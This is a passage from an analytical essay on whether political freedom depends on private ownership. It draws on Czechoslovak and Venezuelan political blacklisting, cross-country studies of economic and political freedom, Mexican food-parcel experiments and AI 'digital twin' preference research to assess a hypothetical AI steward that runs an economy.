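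Czechoslovak law should have prevented this. The constitution guaranteed everyone the right to work, with no political conditions. The government had assured the International Labour Organization, the United Nations agency for workers' rights, that its revised labor code made political dismissals impossible. But the public prosecutor treated signing the Charter as a threat to state security, and the courts agreed without having the text read out. The judges were employed by the same state that had dismissed the workers, and according to the letter, they feared for their own positions.

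### What a signature cost in Venezuela

Venezuelans who opposed their president had many more places to look for work. Hugo Chávez, elected in 1998, introduced a constitution that let voters petition for a referendum on removing an elected official. His opponents collected signatures three times. More than 4.7 million people signed at least once, and the third petition, in late 2003, forced a vote. Chávez won it in August 2004 with over 59 percent.

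Chávez had warned on television that everyone who signed against him would leave a name, an identity number and a fingerprint. Luis Tascón, a legislator who supported him, posted the signatories' names online, officially so that people could check for forgeries. A computer program called Maisanta then let officials type in the identity number of any of 12.4 million voters and see whether that person had signed the third petition. It also showed whether the person took part in some of the government's social programs.

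*The Price of Political Opposition* (Hsieh, Miguel and colleagues, 2009) used this database to measure what happened to the people in it. Because the national household survey recorded work and income but not names, the researchers matched its respondents to voters by sex, date of birth and parish, a district of about 25,000 people on average. Few people in a parish have the same sex and date of birth, so the researchers could usually tell whether a respondent had signed. They matched 145,937 people and gave more weight to those from parishes where matching had worked less often.

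Signers had earned about 9.5 percent more than other people before the petitions, partly because they had more schooling, so a simple comparison of incomes afterward would mislead. The researchers looked instead at how the gap changed. In simplified form, they estimated

earnings = year effect + b × S + c × (S × A) + error,

where earnings are in logarithms, S is 1 for a signer and 0 for anyone else, and A is 1 in 2005–2006 and 0 before. The number b captures the lasting difference between the groups, and c captures how much that difference changed after officials had the list.

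Signers' earnings were roughly steady relative to everyone else's from 1997 to 2004, then fell by about 5 percent. In the published version, Hsieh, Miguel and colleagues (2011) also found that signers' employment rate fell by 1.3 percentage points. The 5 percent is an average over people who still had some income, and some of them could have lost much more. The average would be the same if one signer in ten lost half their earnings and the others lost nothing.

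The losses fell on the people the government's list identified, which is the best evidence that the list caused them. Maisanta showed only who had signed the third petition. Those signers lost about 9 percent of their earnings, while people who had signed only the earlier petitions had no measurable loss. Earnings also did not fall for non-signers who had similar schooling or worked in occupations and industries where signers were common. However, third-petition signers were already earning about 3 percent less in 2003–2004 than the earlier pattern would predict. Retaliation may have begun before Maisanta spread, or some people may have signed because they were already doing badly.

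Signers' share of public jobs fell by about a tenth, and more of them worked in the informal economy, where pay and security are usually worse. In a separate 2008 survey, about 10 percent of people who had changed jobs since 2002 said politics was part of the reason.

The 2009 version also estimates the cost to the whole economy. It assumes that workers and employers share equally the gain from a good job match, so the economy loses twice what the worker loses. Signers were 33.7 percent of adults in the survey, which gives a loss of 2 × 5% × 33.7% ≈ 3.4 percent of national output. The researchers call this a rough calculation. It is probably too high if government supporters took the lost jobs and did them nearly as well, because they would have gained part of what the signers lost.

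Human Rights Watch's *Political Discrimination* describes several cases. A government banking agency dismissed more than 80 employees after colleagues circulated a list grading everyone's politics from 1 to 6. At another agency, four of the 22 employees had signed, and all four received dismissal letters. One kept his job after insisting that somebody had misused his identity card and promising to withdraw his name. A state agency refused a 98-year-old woman the medicines it had long supplied, and the program's secretary told her family it was because she had signed. Her case is closer to the Hales' position than the dismissals are, because she depended on the state for goods rather than a wage.

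Officials could also influence hiring at private firms. The state oil company dismissed more than 18,000 people who had taken part in a strike that began in December 2002, and told its contractors not to hire them. In 2007 a private manufacturer that sold to state companies advertised for staff who were preferably not on public lists of government opponents. These firms formally made their own hiring decisions, but those that wanted the state's business had a reason to follow the blacklist.

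### Private money for the opposition

A salary can support one dissident, but an opposition party needs far more money. In *Can Capitalism Save Democracy?*, the political scientists Sinanoglu, Way and Levitsky (2025) argue that private firms often provide it. Mexican businesses supported the National Action Party for two decades before it beat the long-ruling party in 2000, and Brazilian business leaders backed the parties that called for an end to military rule in the early 1980s. In Kenya, entrepreneurs helped Mwai Kibaki defeat the ruling party in 2002, after financial reforms had reduced the government's control over credit. When Ukrainians protested against a stolen election in 2004, private donors paid for their tents, heaters and food, and for thousands of video cameras to record fraud.

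These examples fit Friedman's account of patrons, though the patrons here include companies as well as rich individuals. They show that private money can sustain an opposition, but not how often it is decisive. Donors also have their own aims, and Sinanoglu and colleagues acknowledge that big business supported dictators in Germany in the early 1930s and in Latin America during the Cold War.

Mikhail Khodorkovsky's wealth did not protect him from the Russian government. He was the country's richest man when he began funding opposition parties in the early 2000s. The government prosecuted him for tax fraud and imprisoned him for ten years, and other Russian business leaders did almost nothing in response. In Turkey, tax officials raided companies belonging to the country's largest conglomerate in 2013, shortly after Recep Tayyip Erdoğan accused one of its hotels of sheltering protesters.

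Sinanoglu and colleagues concede that rich democracies are vulnerable too. Governments everywhere decide which firms to audit, license and investigate for monopoly, and the US government alone awarded $759 billion in contracts in 2023. They recommend protecting tax officials and other civil servants from political interference. Their remedy relies on both law and private wealth, because owners can stay independent of the government only as long as courts and officials are free from political control.

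### When private employers punish opinion

Friedman knew that private employers can punish opinion too. From 1947, Hollywood studios refused to hire about 150 writers they suspected of communist sympathies. Friedman condemned the blacklist as collusion, but he thought it failed because profit gave producers a reason to break it. One blacklisted writer, Dalton Trumbo, won an Oscar under the name Robert Rich, and blacklisted writers reportedly worked on at least 15 percent of current films by 1959. Friedman doubted that any of them would have found work if the government had owned the studios.

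But the blacklist lasted more than a decade, and many writers got around it only by hiding their identities, which actors could not have done. The market protected some of the writers' income but not their freedom to hold their views openly. Friedman had a better example in the people who lost government jobs during the anti-communist investigations of the 1950s. Many of them apparently moved into small business, trade and farming, where customers neither knew nor cared about their politics. He admitted that they suffered for their views, perhaps unjustly, but not enough to make holding those views impossible.

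The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson thinks this kind of power is a normal part of working life. In her book *Private Government*, she compares many American workplaces to dictatorships. She says in an interview with Burghgrave (2017), *Where Despots Rule*, that managers govern workers without being accountable to them. American employers can generally dismiss people for their speech or politics, according to Kragie (2023), although most states protect at least some of what workers say or do off duty. American Affairs cites an estimate that bosses have pressed seven million American workers to favor a candidate or cause by threatening job losses, pay cuts or closures. The estimate does not show how many bosses carried out their threats.

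The economist Tyler Cowen, in a reply printed in Anderson's book, defends an employer's right to dismiss people for what they post online, partly because racist or sexist posts can make work worse for colleagues. Anderson accepts that governments can punish much more harshly than employers can. The Economic Policy Institute's *Was it something I said?* adds that changing jobs is generally easier than moving to another country. A worker whose boss dislikes her politics is therefore better off than a Charter 77 signatory, but less free than Friedman's account of competing employers suggests, especially if she needs this month's wages.

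A fully automated economy would have few such bosses. Many workers today can't put up a political poster without worrying about their manager, but Ruth could if her income no longer depended on a job. The Hales would depend on one very powerful AI, which we assume never punishes people for their opinions, instead of many less powerful employers who sometimes do.

### Would people speak freely to a steward that never retaliates?

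We can't tell from either country whether dependence alone silences people, because both governments retaliated against dissidents. In Hsieh and colleagues' model, a person signs a petition if T > πP, where T is how strongly they oppose the ruler, π is the probability that the ruler stays in power, and P is the punishment for signing. A benevolent steward would set P at zero, so the model predicts that anyone with even a slight objection would speak up.

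People act on the punishment they expect, though, whatever the steward intends. Suppose Ruth thinks there is a one-in-twenty chance that her family will someday lose everything it receives if she criticizes the steward. Her expected loss is then 5 percent, about what Venezuelan signers lost on average, but she may well fear it more because it could ruin her. A steward controls so much that even a little doubt about its future conduct could keep people quiet.

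Such doubt would be reasonable, because even if the steward is kind today, somebody could change its instructions, and it would still have a record of who had said what. Venezuelans signed a petition that their constitution allowed, and officials later used the names for another purpose. But fear did not stop everyone. When the electoral authority could not verify 1.2 million signatures on the third petition, more than half of the people named came back in May 2004 to confirm theirs, after months of threats. The rest may have been afraid or too busy, or may never have signed.

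One remedy would be an income that nobody could take away. Friedman imagined a socialist government "anxious to preserve freedom" that set up an office to fund its own critics. He thought the office could not choose fairly between applicants and would run out of money if it paid everyone who asked. An equal allotment for every adult avoids both problems because nobody has to apply as a critic. If 200 households each gave 1 percent of their allotment to Ruth's campaign, it could support two households full-time. Friedman would reply that she must first persuade 200 households, when one rich patron might have been enough. Needing that many supporters is a real disadvantage for a new or very unpopular cause.

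A legal entitlement protects people only if it is enforced. Czechoslovakia's constitutional right to work did not protect the people whom the state dismissed for signing the Charter. Venezuela's constitution banned political discrimination in employment, and a court ordered the banking agency to reinstate several of the people it had dismissed. A ruler may also get around an entitlement, as Kuwait has done by withdrawing people's citizenship. But private property is a legal entitlement too, and Khodorkovsky's shares did not protect him. In each case, protection depends on whether the people who enforce the right can defy the ruler and still make a living. Under a steward, judges and the technicians who carried out their orders would need allotments that the steward could not stop.

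Money would not be enough either, because Ruth would still need to get a hall and computing power from the steward, just as Friedman's campaigner had to buy paper from the government. A law could require the steward to fill any order a household could pay for, without asking its purpose. If the Hales could rely on that law and on their allotment, the steward would no longer have the final say over that part of the economy. The family would then have much of what Friedman wanted from private property.

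## State ownership and political freedom across countries

Friedman knew of no politically free society that had run most of its economy without something like a market. Researchers have since scored nearly every country's economic and political freedom year by year, so they can look for exceptions he might have missed. Their datasets provide the broadest test of the Hayek-Friedman hypothesis, covering far more countries than Britain, Czechoslovakia and Venezuela, but they contain only a few numbers for each country in them.

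### What would count as an exception

Hayek and Friedman thought no country could stay politically free for long without a market economy. They did not think a market economy was enough, because a dictatorship can have one too. Augusto Pinochet, the general who seized power in Chile in 1973, privatized state companies and opened the country to trade while his security forces tortured and killed opponents. Singapore has long ranked near the top of indexes of economic freedom, but Freedom House, an American organization that assesses political rights and civil liberties worldwide, rates it only partly free.

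Neither country contradicts the hypothesis. Only a free country with a mostly state-owned economy would do that, and it would have to last.

| | Politically free | Not politically free |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly private economy | Britain | Chile under Pinochet |
| Mostly state-owned economy | None for long, if the hypothesis is right | Communist Czechoslovakia |

### How researchers score a country

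Most studies measure economic freedom with an index from the Fraser Institute in Canada or the Heritage Foundation in the United States, which both favor free markets. Fraser's index combines scores for the size of government, the legal system and property rights, sound money, freedom to trade internationally, and regulation. High inflation or tariffs can therefore lower a country's score even if nearly all its firms are privately owned.

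Researchers measure political freedom with Freedom House's ratings, the Polity project's scores for how governments gain and share power, or data from the Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem) project. About half of V-Dem's indicators are facts from documents such as constitutions. The rest are judgments, with typically five experts rating a country on each question, according to V-Dem's *Varieties of Democracy Dataset*. A statistical model combines their ratings.

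Some of these measures overlap. V-Dem lists property rights among civil liberties, and Fraser counts them as part of economic freedom. A government that took over the courts and seized a newspaper's offices would lose points on both, so the two scores would move together even if markets had no effect on politics.

V-Dem also asks its experts how much of the economy the state owns or directly controls. They answer on a scale from 0 to 4, where 4 means the state holds very little valuable capital. Taxes and public spending don't count, so a generous welfare state with private firms can score near 4. This measure is closer to Hayek's concern than an index that includes inflation. But V-Dem lists both this question and freedom of discussion under civil liberties, so the same expert may score a country on both. An expert who thinks of the country as communist might give it low scores on both.

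### The search for exceptions

Lawson and Clark (2010), in *Examining the Hayek-Friedman hypothesis on economic and political freedom*, studied up to 123 countries, as far back as 1970. They found relatively few that combined high political freedom with low economic freedom, and the number fell over time. They judged the hypothesis to hold up fairly well.

The fall in exceptions is hard to interpret because an exception can disappear when a free country loses its political freedom, as Friedman would expect, or when it frees its economy and stays democratic. Lawson and Clark discuss both Venezuela and Israel. Venezuela lost much of its economic and political freedom under Chávez and his successor. Israel held free elections throughout the 1970s and 1980s, while its government and main trade union federation owned a large part of industry, and it continued to hold them as it later moved toward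 a freer market. Its history suggests that a democracy can survive for decades with a heavily controlled economy, though Israelis always had many private employers too.

Benzecry, Reinarts and Smith (2024) argue in *You have nothing to lose but your chains?* that Friedman thought political freedom needed economic freedom, while Hayek thought it needed private ownership of the means of production, such as land and factories. India's history counts against Friedman's claim but not Hayek's. Until 1991 Indian firms needed government licenses for many of their investments, which counts as low economic freedom, but private owners still held most farms and many factories. India was a democracy for nearly all of that time.

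To test Hayek's claim, Benzecry and colleagues compared V-Dem's state ownership scores with its index of political civil liberties, which covers freedoms such as open discussion and forming parties. They found no country that kept its political freedom continuously under state ownership. The only exceptions to Hayek's claim were temporary, in countries such as Belarus and Ukraine during their transitions. In an earlier version with data going back to 1789, Reinarts, Benzecry and Smith (2023) found one robust exception, Belarus in 1991, and a few more when they also counted mixed economies with moderate to heavy state ownership.

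Belarus and Ukraine became exceptions because Soviet rule collapsed before anyone could sell the factories. For a short time, people could criticize the government while it still owned nearly everything. In Belarus, Alexander Lukashenko won the presidency in 1994, kept most large firms in state hands and became a dictator, much as Hayek would have predicted. But a state that is falling apart can hardly use its power as an owner, so we can learn little from those early years about life under a functioning planner.

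In *Socialism*, the same team (Benzecry, Reinarts and Smith, 2025) applied Friedman's argument about employers to universities, reasoning that a professor has little protection when the state is the only possible employer and funder. Their data cover 180 countries, many of them since 1900. No country with a state-owned economy scored above 0.7 out of 1 on V-Dem's academic freedom index in any year. A few did score above 3 out of 4 on one component, the freedom to exchange and publish research, including Zambia from 1980 to 1990 and Bosnia from 1992 to 1995. Zambia was a one-party state for almost all of that period and Bosnia was at war, which suggests that single scores can be unreliable. Benzecry and colleagues acknowledge that the index may capture state censorship better than pressure from companies or other academics.

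The overall pattern is still very strong. Sinanoglu and colleagues find that almost all countries with heavily state-controlled economies are authoritarian, and that all but a tiny fraction of economically liberal countries are democratic. They exclude oil states when describing how common democracy is among rich countries with large private sectors. They also think protecting property helps democracy only up to a point, and see no reason to believe democracy needs extreme deregulation. Their account fits Hayek's version better than Friedman's, since people can be independent of the government while paying high taxes.

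### Whether markets come first

Comparing many countries at one point in time cannot show whether markets support freedom or free people choose markets, so some researchers have looked at whether markets or freedom changes first.

*The Hayek–Friedman hypothesis on the press* (Bjørnskov 2017) combined Freedom House's ratings of press freedom with Heritage's index of economic freedom for 1993 to 2011. When economic freedom improved, press freedom tended to improve afterward. Most of this association came from market openness, meaning how easily goods and investment can enter a country. This may be because a newspaper that can buy paper or raise money abroad depends less on its own government. Since the economic reforms came first, a freer press is less likely to have caused them, but a new government might have planned to free both trade and the press and started with trade.

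In *Neoliberalism and Globalization Are Not Undermining Democracy*, Branilović and Rutar (2025) examined more than 140 countries from 1980 to 2022 to see whether free-market reforms had contributed to the recent decline of democracy. Countries whose Fraser scores rose tended to do better on all five measures of democracy, both over the whole period and from 2000 onward. From 2011 to 2022, however, three of the five measures showed no correlation with economic freedom, though a real link might be hard to detect over twelve years because institutions change slowly. In their summary for the Cato Institute, a think tank that favors free markets, they describe their results as associations and say they think economic freedom and democracy probably influence each other.

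The parts of Fraser's index that contributed most to the correlation were the legal system and property rights, light regulation, and free international trade. The contribution of the legal and property rights part could partly reflect overlap with measures of political freedom. Overlap does not explain the whole correlation, because it also appeared with V-Dem's electoral democracy index, which does not score property rights.

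Other economists have questioned an earlier finding that democracy and economic freedom are tied together in the long run. The finding depends on how long shocks last. Suppose a country's score, measured from its usual level, follows

xₜ = φxₜ₋₁ + eₜ,

where xₜ is this year's score, xₜ₋₁ is last year's and eₜ is a random shock. If φ = 1, the series has what statisticians call a unit root. Every shock then lasts forever, and the score can wander anywhere. If φ = 0.9, half of a shock has faded after about seven years. Two series that each wander in this way are cointegrated if they never drift far apart for long, like two drunk friends holding the same rope.

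Russell Sobel and Christopher Coyne reported in 2011 that democracy and economic freedom were cointegrated, meaning that they were tied together in the long run. O'Reilly and Murphy (2025), in *Freedom from unit roots?*, repeated the analysis with later data, V-Dem's fuller measure of democracy and newer tests. They found no unit root in either series across the full set of countries, so the two cannot be cointegrated there. Democracy and economic freedom could still influence each other, but this evidence for a permanent tie no longer holds. O'Reilly and Murphy used another method to identify a smaller group of countries where the tie may exist.

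In a second paper, *Sequencing institutional development*, Murphy and O'Reilly (2026) studied which institutions tend to come first, using data on 99 countries from 1975 to 2020. They tested for Granger causality. One variable Granger-causes another if its past helps predict the other's future better than the other's own past does alone. State capacity, meaning how well a government can carry out its policies, Granger-caused economic freedom. An unusually large rise in capacity, of one standard deviation, raised economic freedom by more than one standard deviation over 15 years. Spain and Taiwan both built effective states before they freed their economies. But neither state capacity nor economic freedom Granger-caused democracy, and Murphy and O'Reilly conclude that a country can democratize without first having either.

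Their result counts against the idea that dictatorships must build markets before they can hold free elections. It counts much less against Hayek and Friedman, who were mainly concerned with whether freedom could last. A necessary condition can also be a poor predictor. Fires need oxygen, but measuring the oxygen in houses would not help predict which will burn, because every house has enough. Kapás and Czeglédi propose a weaker version of the hypothesis in *Political and Economic Freedom, and the Social Orders* that fits these findings better. A country may become politically free without economic freedom but needs it to stay that way, at least if anyone there can set up a business or a party.

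### When dictators open their economies

In the 1980s and 1990s, many economists and Western governments expected free-market reforms to weaken dictators, because people who no longer relied on the state for jobs and credit could organize against it. In *The Road to Repression* (2025), the political scientist José Kaire asks why so many dictatorships became more violent instead.

His answer depends on the party officials, military officers and other insiders who keep a dictator in power. Reform threatens them because it can enrich outsiders who may later want a share of power. If the insiders are strong enough to stage a coup, the dictator has to reassure them. Canceling the reforms would anger the foreign governments and lenders who demanded them, so he keeps the reforms and cracks down on the opposition to show the insiders that he will still protect their position. Mexico's presidents,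 for example, began repressing opponents they had tolerated for years, to compensate the ruling party's elite for accepting reforms.

If the insiders are weak, the dictator doesn't need this bargain, and reform can protect the public as its supporters hoped. The earlier article *Compensating Autocratic Elites* (2019) reports statistical evidence from autocracies around the world that liberalization goes with more repression only where elites could plausibly rebel.

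In a 2026 interview, *Strong economies, strongman leaders*, Kaire said that about half of all autocracies had become more repressive after opening their economies, and that most of the dictatorships that liberalized had become more repressive. Both estimates can be true if some autocracies never liberalized. For example, if 80 out of 100 autocracies liberalized and 50 of those became more repressive, that would be half of all autocracies but about 63 percent of those that liberalized. Neither estimate measures how much repression increased.

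Kaire expects the same pattern in Cuba, where the party and the army have become more independent of the leader while the United States presses for reform. He is less sure about Venezuela, where it is still unclear how much power regime insiders gained after American forces removed President Nicolás Maduro in January 2026.

Hayek and Friedman never claimed that markets were sufficient for freedom, so these findings do not contradict their hypothesis. Mexico did eventually become freer, and the opposition won the presidency in 2000. But the findings give less reason to hope that private ownership alone will quickly produce freedom. They also suggest that how a ruler treats the public depends heavily on who could overthrow him. An AI steward would not need to appease generals, but the people who write its instructions might. If officials had gained influence through the steward, a plan to return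 its powers to households could threaten them, just as market reforms threatened Mexico's ruling party.

### Why planned economies have not been free

Communist parties introduced most of the fully planned economies in the data, and nearly all of them banned their rivals at about the same time. In simplified form, a researcher wants to estimate

freedom = a + b × S + c × R + error,

where S is 1 if the state owns the economy and R is 1 if a single party rules. If S and R are always equal, the data reveal only the sum b + c. State ownership might have destroyed freedom, or one-party rule might have done it alone. Adding more years of Soviet history doesn't help, because S and R stay the same in all of them.

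There are also far fewer independent cases than countries. The Soviet Union imposed its system on Poland, Hungary, East Germany and several of their neighbors, so these countries reflect something close to a single decision, like the employers in the last section who shared a blacklist. Suppose there were only 20 independent attempts at full state ownership and none stayed free. The true chance of staying free could still be as high as 14 percent, because at that rate 20 failures in a row would happen about one time in twenty. With five attempts, it could be as high as 45 percent.

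Elected governments have occasionally tried to go much further than Britain did. Salvador Allende, who won Chile's presidency in 1970, nationalized the copper mines, most banks and many factories. Pinochet's coup ended his program after three years. In a dataset, Chile appears as a country that moved toward state ownership and then lost its freedom, but an opponent of the planning took that freedom away.

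Free planned economies may also be so rare because voters in free countries abandon planning. Britain kept its elections and gave up many of its controls, so it never became a planned economy. If every democracy that experimented with planning did the same, researchers would find no free planned economies even if planning had never harmed freedom. Planned economies have usually performed badly, which gave voters a good reason to abandon them. A competent steward would remove that reason. Voters might keep reelecting a government that promised to leave the steward in charge, and their country would then be both free and planned, a combination nobody has found so far.

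None of these datasets includes a planner that was both competent and benevolent. Planned economies may have lost their freedom because their rulers were hostile to it or needed force to hide their failures. In that case, the record is little guide to how a steward that is neither hostile nor failing would affect freedom. But if the cause was that everyone depended on a single supplier, the record is a serious warning. The figures fit both explanations about equally well. Still, no country has stayed free for long after its government took over nearly all production, so anyone who proposes a steward has to explain why the result would be different. Good intentions are only part of an answer, because many of the people who supported those governments meant well too.

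The datasets might not count a steward as concentrated control, because V-Dem's experts rate what the state owns. If a private company owned the steward and the farms, factories and apartments it managed, the country could score close to 4, like one with thousands of competing firms, even though Ruth would still have only one place to get her clay.

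## Food parcels, cash and predicted preferences

A steward that is Ruth's only source of clay could still let her decide how much she wants. It could give each household credits to spend, or it could work out what each household needs and deliver it. Governments make a similar choice on a smaller scale when they help poor families. In the early 2000s, Mexico's government ran a randomized experiment that gave some families cash and others food parcels. The experiment shows what happens when a well-meaning allocator picks people's groceries, though these families still bought most of their food themselves.

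### The Mexican food parcels

The Programa de Apoyo Alimentario, a food aid program for poor villages, gave families a monthly parcel that nutritionists had designed. It held corn flour, rice, beans, pasta, biscuits, vegetable oil and fortified powdered milk, with a few extras such as lentils, canned fish and cereal. According to J-PAL's *The Price Effects of Cash Versus In-Kind Transfers in Mexico*, local food shops typically sold all of these items, so a family with money could have bought nearly everything in the parcel.

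The government randomly assigned 208 villages in eight southern states to four groups. The first received food parcels and classes on health and nutrition, the second received only the parcels, the third received the classes and 150 pesos a month, then worth about $15, and the fourth received nothing. Cunha (2012), in *Testing Paternalism*, compared the groups using surveys from before the program and from late 2005. He combined the two parcel groups because many villages that were not supposed to hold classes held them anyway.

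The parcel was worth more than the cash. The government paid about 150 pesos wholesale for food that would have cost a family about 205 pesos locally. To compare transfers of equal value, Cunha scaled up the effects of the cash by 205/150.

He measured how far the parcel changed people's diets in two steps. Suppose it holds 3 kilos of powdered milk, and a family with cash would have used only 1 kilo. The parcel then provides 2 kilos too many. If the family uses 2 kilos and sells the rest, the parcel has changed its diet by 1 kilo. For each food,

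change in diet = excess over what the family would have chosen − amount it did not eat.

No family received both parcels and cash, so Cunha compared averages between villages.

The parcels hardly changed how much people ate overall, compared with cash of equal value. Nearly every family ate more than a parcel's worth of food each month, so it could buy less food when the parcel came. The parcels had a much larger effect on which foods people ate. Only about 10 percent of families with cash ate fewer beans than the parcel supplied, but 90 percent used less powdered milk, and most used none. On average, food beyond what families would have eaten with cash made up 62 percent of the parcel's value. Families left about 35 percent of the parcel uneaten, so it changed their diets by about 28 percent of its value, or 57 pesos a month. The survey asked about only one week, so some of the uneaten food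 may have been saved for later.

Families with parcels drank more powdered milk but less liquid milk. Cash of equal value would have raised spending on fruit and vegetables by about 18 pesos per person, compared with 10 pesos for the parcel, though that difference is statistically weak. Families given cash did not spend measurably more on alcohol or tobacco. Women answered most of the surveys and may not have known about all the drinking, but other purchases accounted for more than the whole transfer.

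The share of children who got the recommended amount of iron was 11 percentage points higher with parcels than with the 150 pesos, and for zinc it was 9 points higher. But Cunha found little difference in the children's height, weight, sickness or anemia after about a year of aid. The parcels also cost at least 18 percent more to administer.

Many families may still have been better off with the parcel than with the smaller amount of cash. By Cunha's averages, about 77 pesos' worth of the parcel was food they would have eaten anyway. A family would have gained more from the parcel than from 150 pesos in cash if it valued the other 128 pesos' worth at more than about 57 percent of its shop price (77 + 0.57 × 128 ≈ 150). An allocator that supplies things cheaply can therefore misjudge people's tastes quite badly and still leave them better off.

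The villagers could also undo many of the nutritionists' mistakes. A family that received too much rice could buy less of it, and the program let people sell what they did not want. The Hales could swap things with their neighbors, but they buy nothing independently of the steward, so they have no purchases to cut back. A steward that chose for them would therefore need to know far more about their tastes than the nutritionists knew about the tastes of the villagers, whose families all got the same parcel regardless of size.

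### How well AI predicts one person's choices

Researchers have begun to measure how well AI can do this. They build digital twins, which are language models that use a person's earlier answers to predict how that person would answer new questions.

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, made digital twins of people who had each answered more than 500 questions. They put new questions to both the people and their twins in 19 studies with 164 outcomes. They scored accuracy as 1 minus the average gap between the two answers, measured as a fraction of the answer scale's length. The twins scored 0.748, only slightly above the 0.734 scored by a model given no information about the person. Random answers scored 0.629. A model given only 14 facts, such as age, income and religion, did about as well as the full twin.

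The correlation (r) between the twins' answers and the people's is more informative. It is 0 if the twins' answers don't help predict who will answer higher than whom, and 1 if they line up perfectly with the people's answers. The average was 0.20, and the best setup reached 0.23. The twins' answers also varied less than the people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. The twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate politics, so a steward that relied on them might unintentionally serve unusual people worse.

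Some later results are better. Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026), in *Synthetic Personalities*, reached a correlation of 0.59 with twins of 500 people from a long-running German household survey. But the twins were answering survey questions, and purchases seem harder to predict. Deng, Ye and Candogan (2026), in *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins*, asked a model whether a person would buy a product at a given price. It was right 56 or 57 percent of the time when given the person's whole survey history, and 62 or 63 percent when it used a few relevant answers and rules for applying them. When asked twice, the people themselves gave the same answer 85 percent of the time. The test covered only 30 people and 20 products.

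Larger models that read the whole history were not reliably better than the small one. *Structuring Survey Histories for LLM Digital Twins* (Ye, Deng and Candogan, 2026) found that organizing the history into a profile with separate parts for a person's background, way of deciding and preferences raised accuracy by about 1.2 percentage points, mainly because of the part about preferences. Today's best models are stronger than any in these tests, but survey answers may not contain enough information to predict what someone will buy.

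Purchase records contain more information. In *Large Behavior Model*, Modecrua, Pachtrachai and Kraisingkorn (2026) trained a model for the company Amity on the shopping of 1,500 customers. The model had to distinguish what a customer bought from similar products that the customer did not buy. It did little better than chance when its instructions included no evidence about past purchases, but it was right 95.9 percent of the time when they stated how closely the product resembled the customer's earlier purchases. Such a system could keep the Hales supplied with their usual coffee, but Ruth has never bought a kiln, so her past purchases may not show whether she wants one.

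Twins are more useful for predicting what a population will do than what one person will do. Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, found that twins can reproduce the average result of an experiment while giving little information about which people differ from the average. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) also concludes that a low average error does not show that twins can predict individuals. In *LLM Agent Meets Agentic AI* (2025), simulated shoppers closely matched real ones on whether to buy something, but they chose different products and picked the same items as each other more often than people did. A steward could use twins to decide how many monitors to make long before it could use them to decide which monitor to send to Tom.

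### What people do and what they say they want

The steward could ask people what they want or watch what they choose, instead of guessing. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, compared the two methods with 267 Americans. Each person chose between 13 pairs of lotteries and then wrote instructions for an AI that would choose on their behalf. The AI matched 74 percent of their later choices when it saw the earlier ones, and 71 percent when it read the instructions. Two past choices were as useful as the instructions. Instructions written by an AI worked about as well as the choices, so the difficulty was mostly in putting tastes into words. When people had to pick which version would decide for them, they picked the better one about half the time.

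These results favor watching what people do, but social media companies have done this for years with worse results. Twitter used to rank posts by predicting which ones a user would react to or linger on. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), Milli, Carroll and colleagues showed 806 users the top ten posts from this ranking, mixed with the ten latest posts from accounts they followed. The ranked posts expressed more anger (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility toward political opponents (by 0.24). Users did not prefer the political posts that the ranking selected, even though earlier experiments at Twitter had found that the ranking kept people on the site longer.

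Milli and colleagues also built a feed from the posts users said they valued. It contained less anger and hostility, but may have contained more posts users already agreed with. The young adults in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) thought platforms kept ranking by engagement because it suited their business, not because it reflected what users valued. A benevolent steward has no advertising to sell, so it could avoid that problem. It would still have to decide what counts as Ruth's preference if she says she wants to read more and then spends every evening watching videos.

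### What better predictions would be worth

Suppose Ruth needs an apartment and ten are free. Let V be how much she would really value each one and P the steward's prediction, both measured in standard deviations from the average. If V and P follow bell curves and have correlation r, then

V = rP + error,

where the error averages zero and has nothing to do with P. The steward picks the apartment with the highest P. The highest of ten independent draws from a bell curve is, on average, 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the value that Ruth can expect is

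1.54 × r.

A random apartment would give her 0 on average. The steward's pick would give her 0.31 at r = 0.2, 0.91 at r = 0.59, and about 1.4 at r = 0.9. If she knew her own tastes perfectly and chose for herself, she would get 1.54.

The correlations from the twin studies do not fit this formula exactly, because Peng and colleagues compared different people's answers to one question, while the formula compares different options for one person. The two correlations are close only if the apartments are about equally popular and differ mainly in whom they suit. If one apartment is damp, an allocator with no information about Ruth can still avoid it, so r for the whole choice may be well above 0.2.

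Ruth may also misjudge what she will like. If her guesses correlate 0.8 with how she will feel, she can expect 1.54 × 0.8 ≈ 1.23, and a steward whose predictions correlate 0.9 would do better. The steward can also consider more apartments. The highest of 1,000 draws averages about 3.24, so a steward choosing among 1,000 apartments would need a correlation of only 0.47 to match her perfect choice among ten. But it could show her the ten it ranks highest and let her pick, so its wider search is a reason to take its advice but not to let it decide for her.

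As r approaches 1, the steward's pick becomes as good for Ruth as anything she could choose herself. If welfare means only how well things suit people, there is then no welfare reason to let her choose. Anyone who still objects to the steward choosing for her has to identify something else she loses.

Even a steward that cares only about welfare would have to let people choose some of the time to keep its predictions accurate, because it learns their tastes largely from their choices. If the Hales never chose anything, its evidence about them would become outdated, and nobody could easily check whether r was still 0.9.

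### What choosing adds when the prediction is right

William Hutt based his case for consumer sovereignty on who holds power rather than on how well goods suit people, so it would still hold even if an AI predicted their preferences perfectly.

Modeled welfare also requires the steward to know far more about people than consumer sovereignty does. A shop can sell Ruth a bag of clay without knowing why she wants it. A steward that tries to predict the purchase has to study her, and answers to 500 questions produced a correlation of only about 0.2. Getting close to 1 might require watching nearly everything she does. If she spent credits instead, the steward would need to know only what she ordered.

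Some of the value of a choice comes from who makes it. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon, in his 1986 lectures *The Significance of Choice*, accepted that people often want to choose because they are good judges of what they will like. But he also wanted to choose the pictures on his walls, even if an expert would choose better ones, because he wanted the result to reflect his own taste. Suppose the steward knows which anniversary present would please Ruth most. If it picks the present and Tom hands it over, she gets the best present but learns nothing about what Tom thinks of her. Scanlon added that denying people a choice that others usually have can mark them as incompetent. This might be less insulting if the steward chose for everyone.

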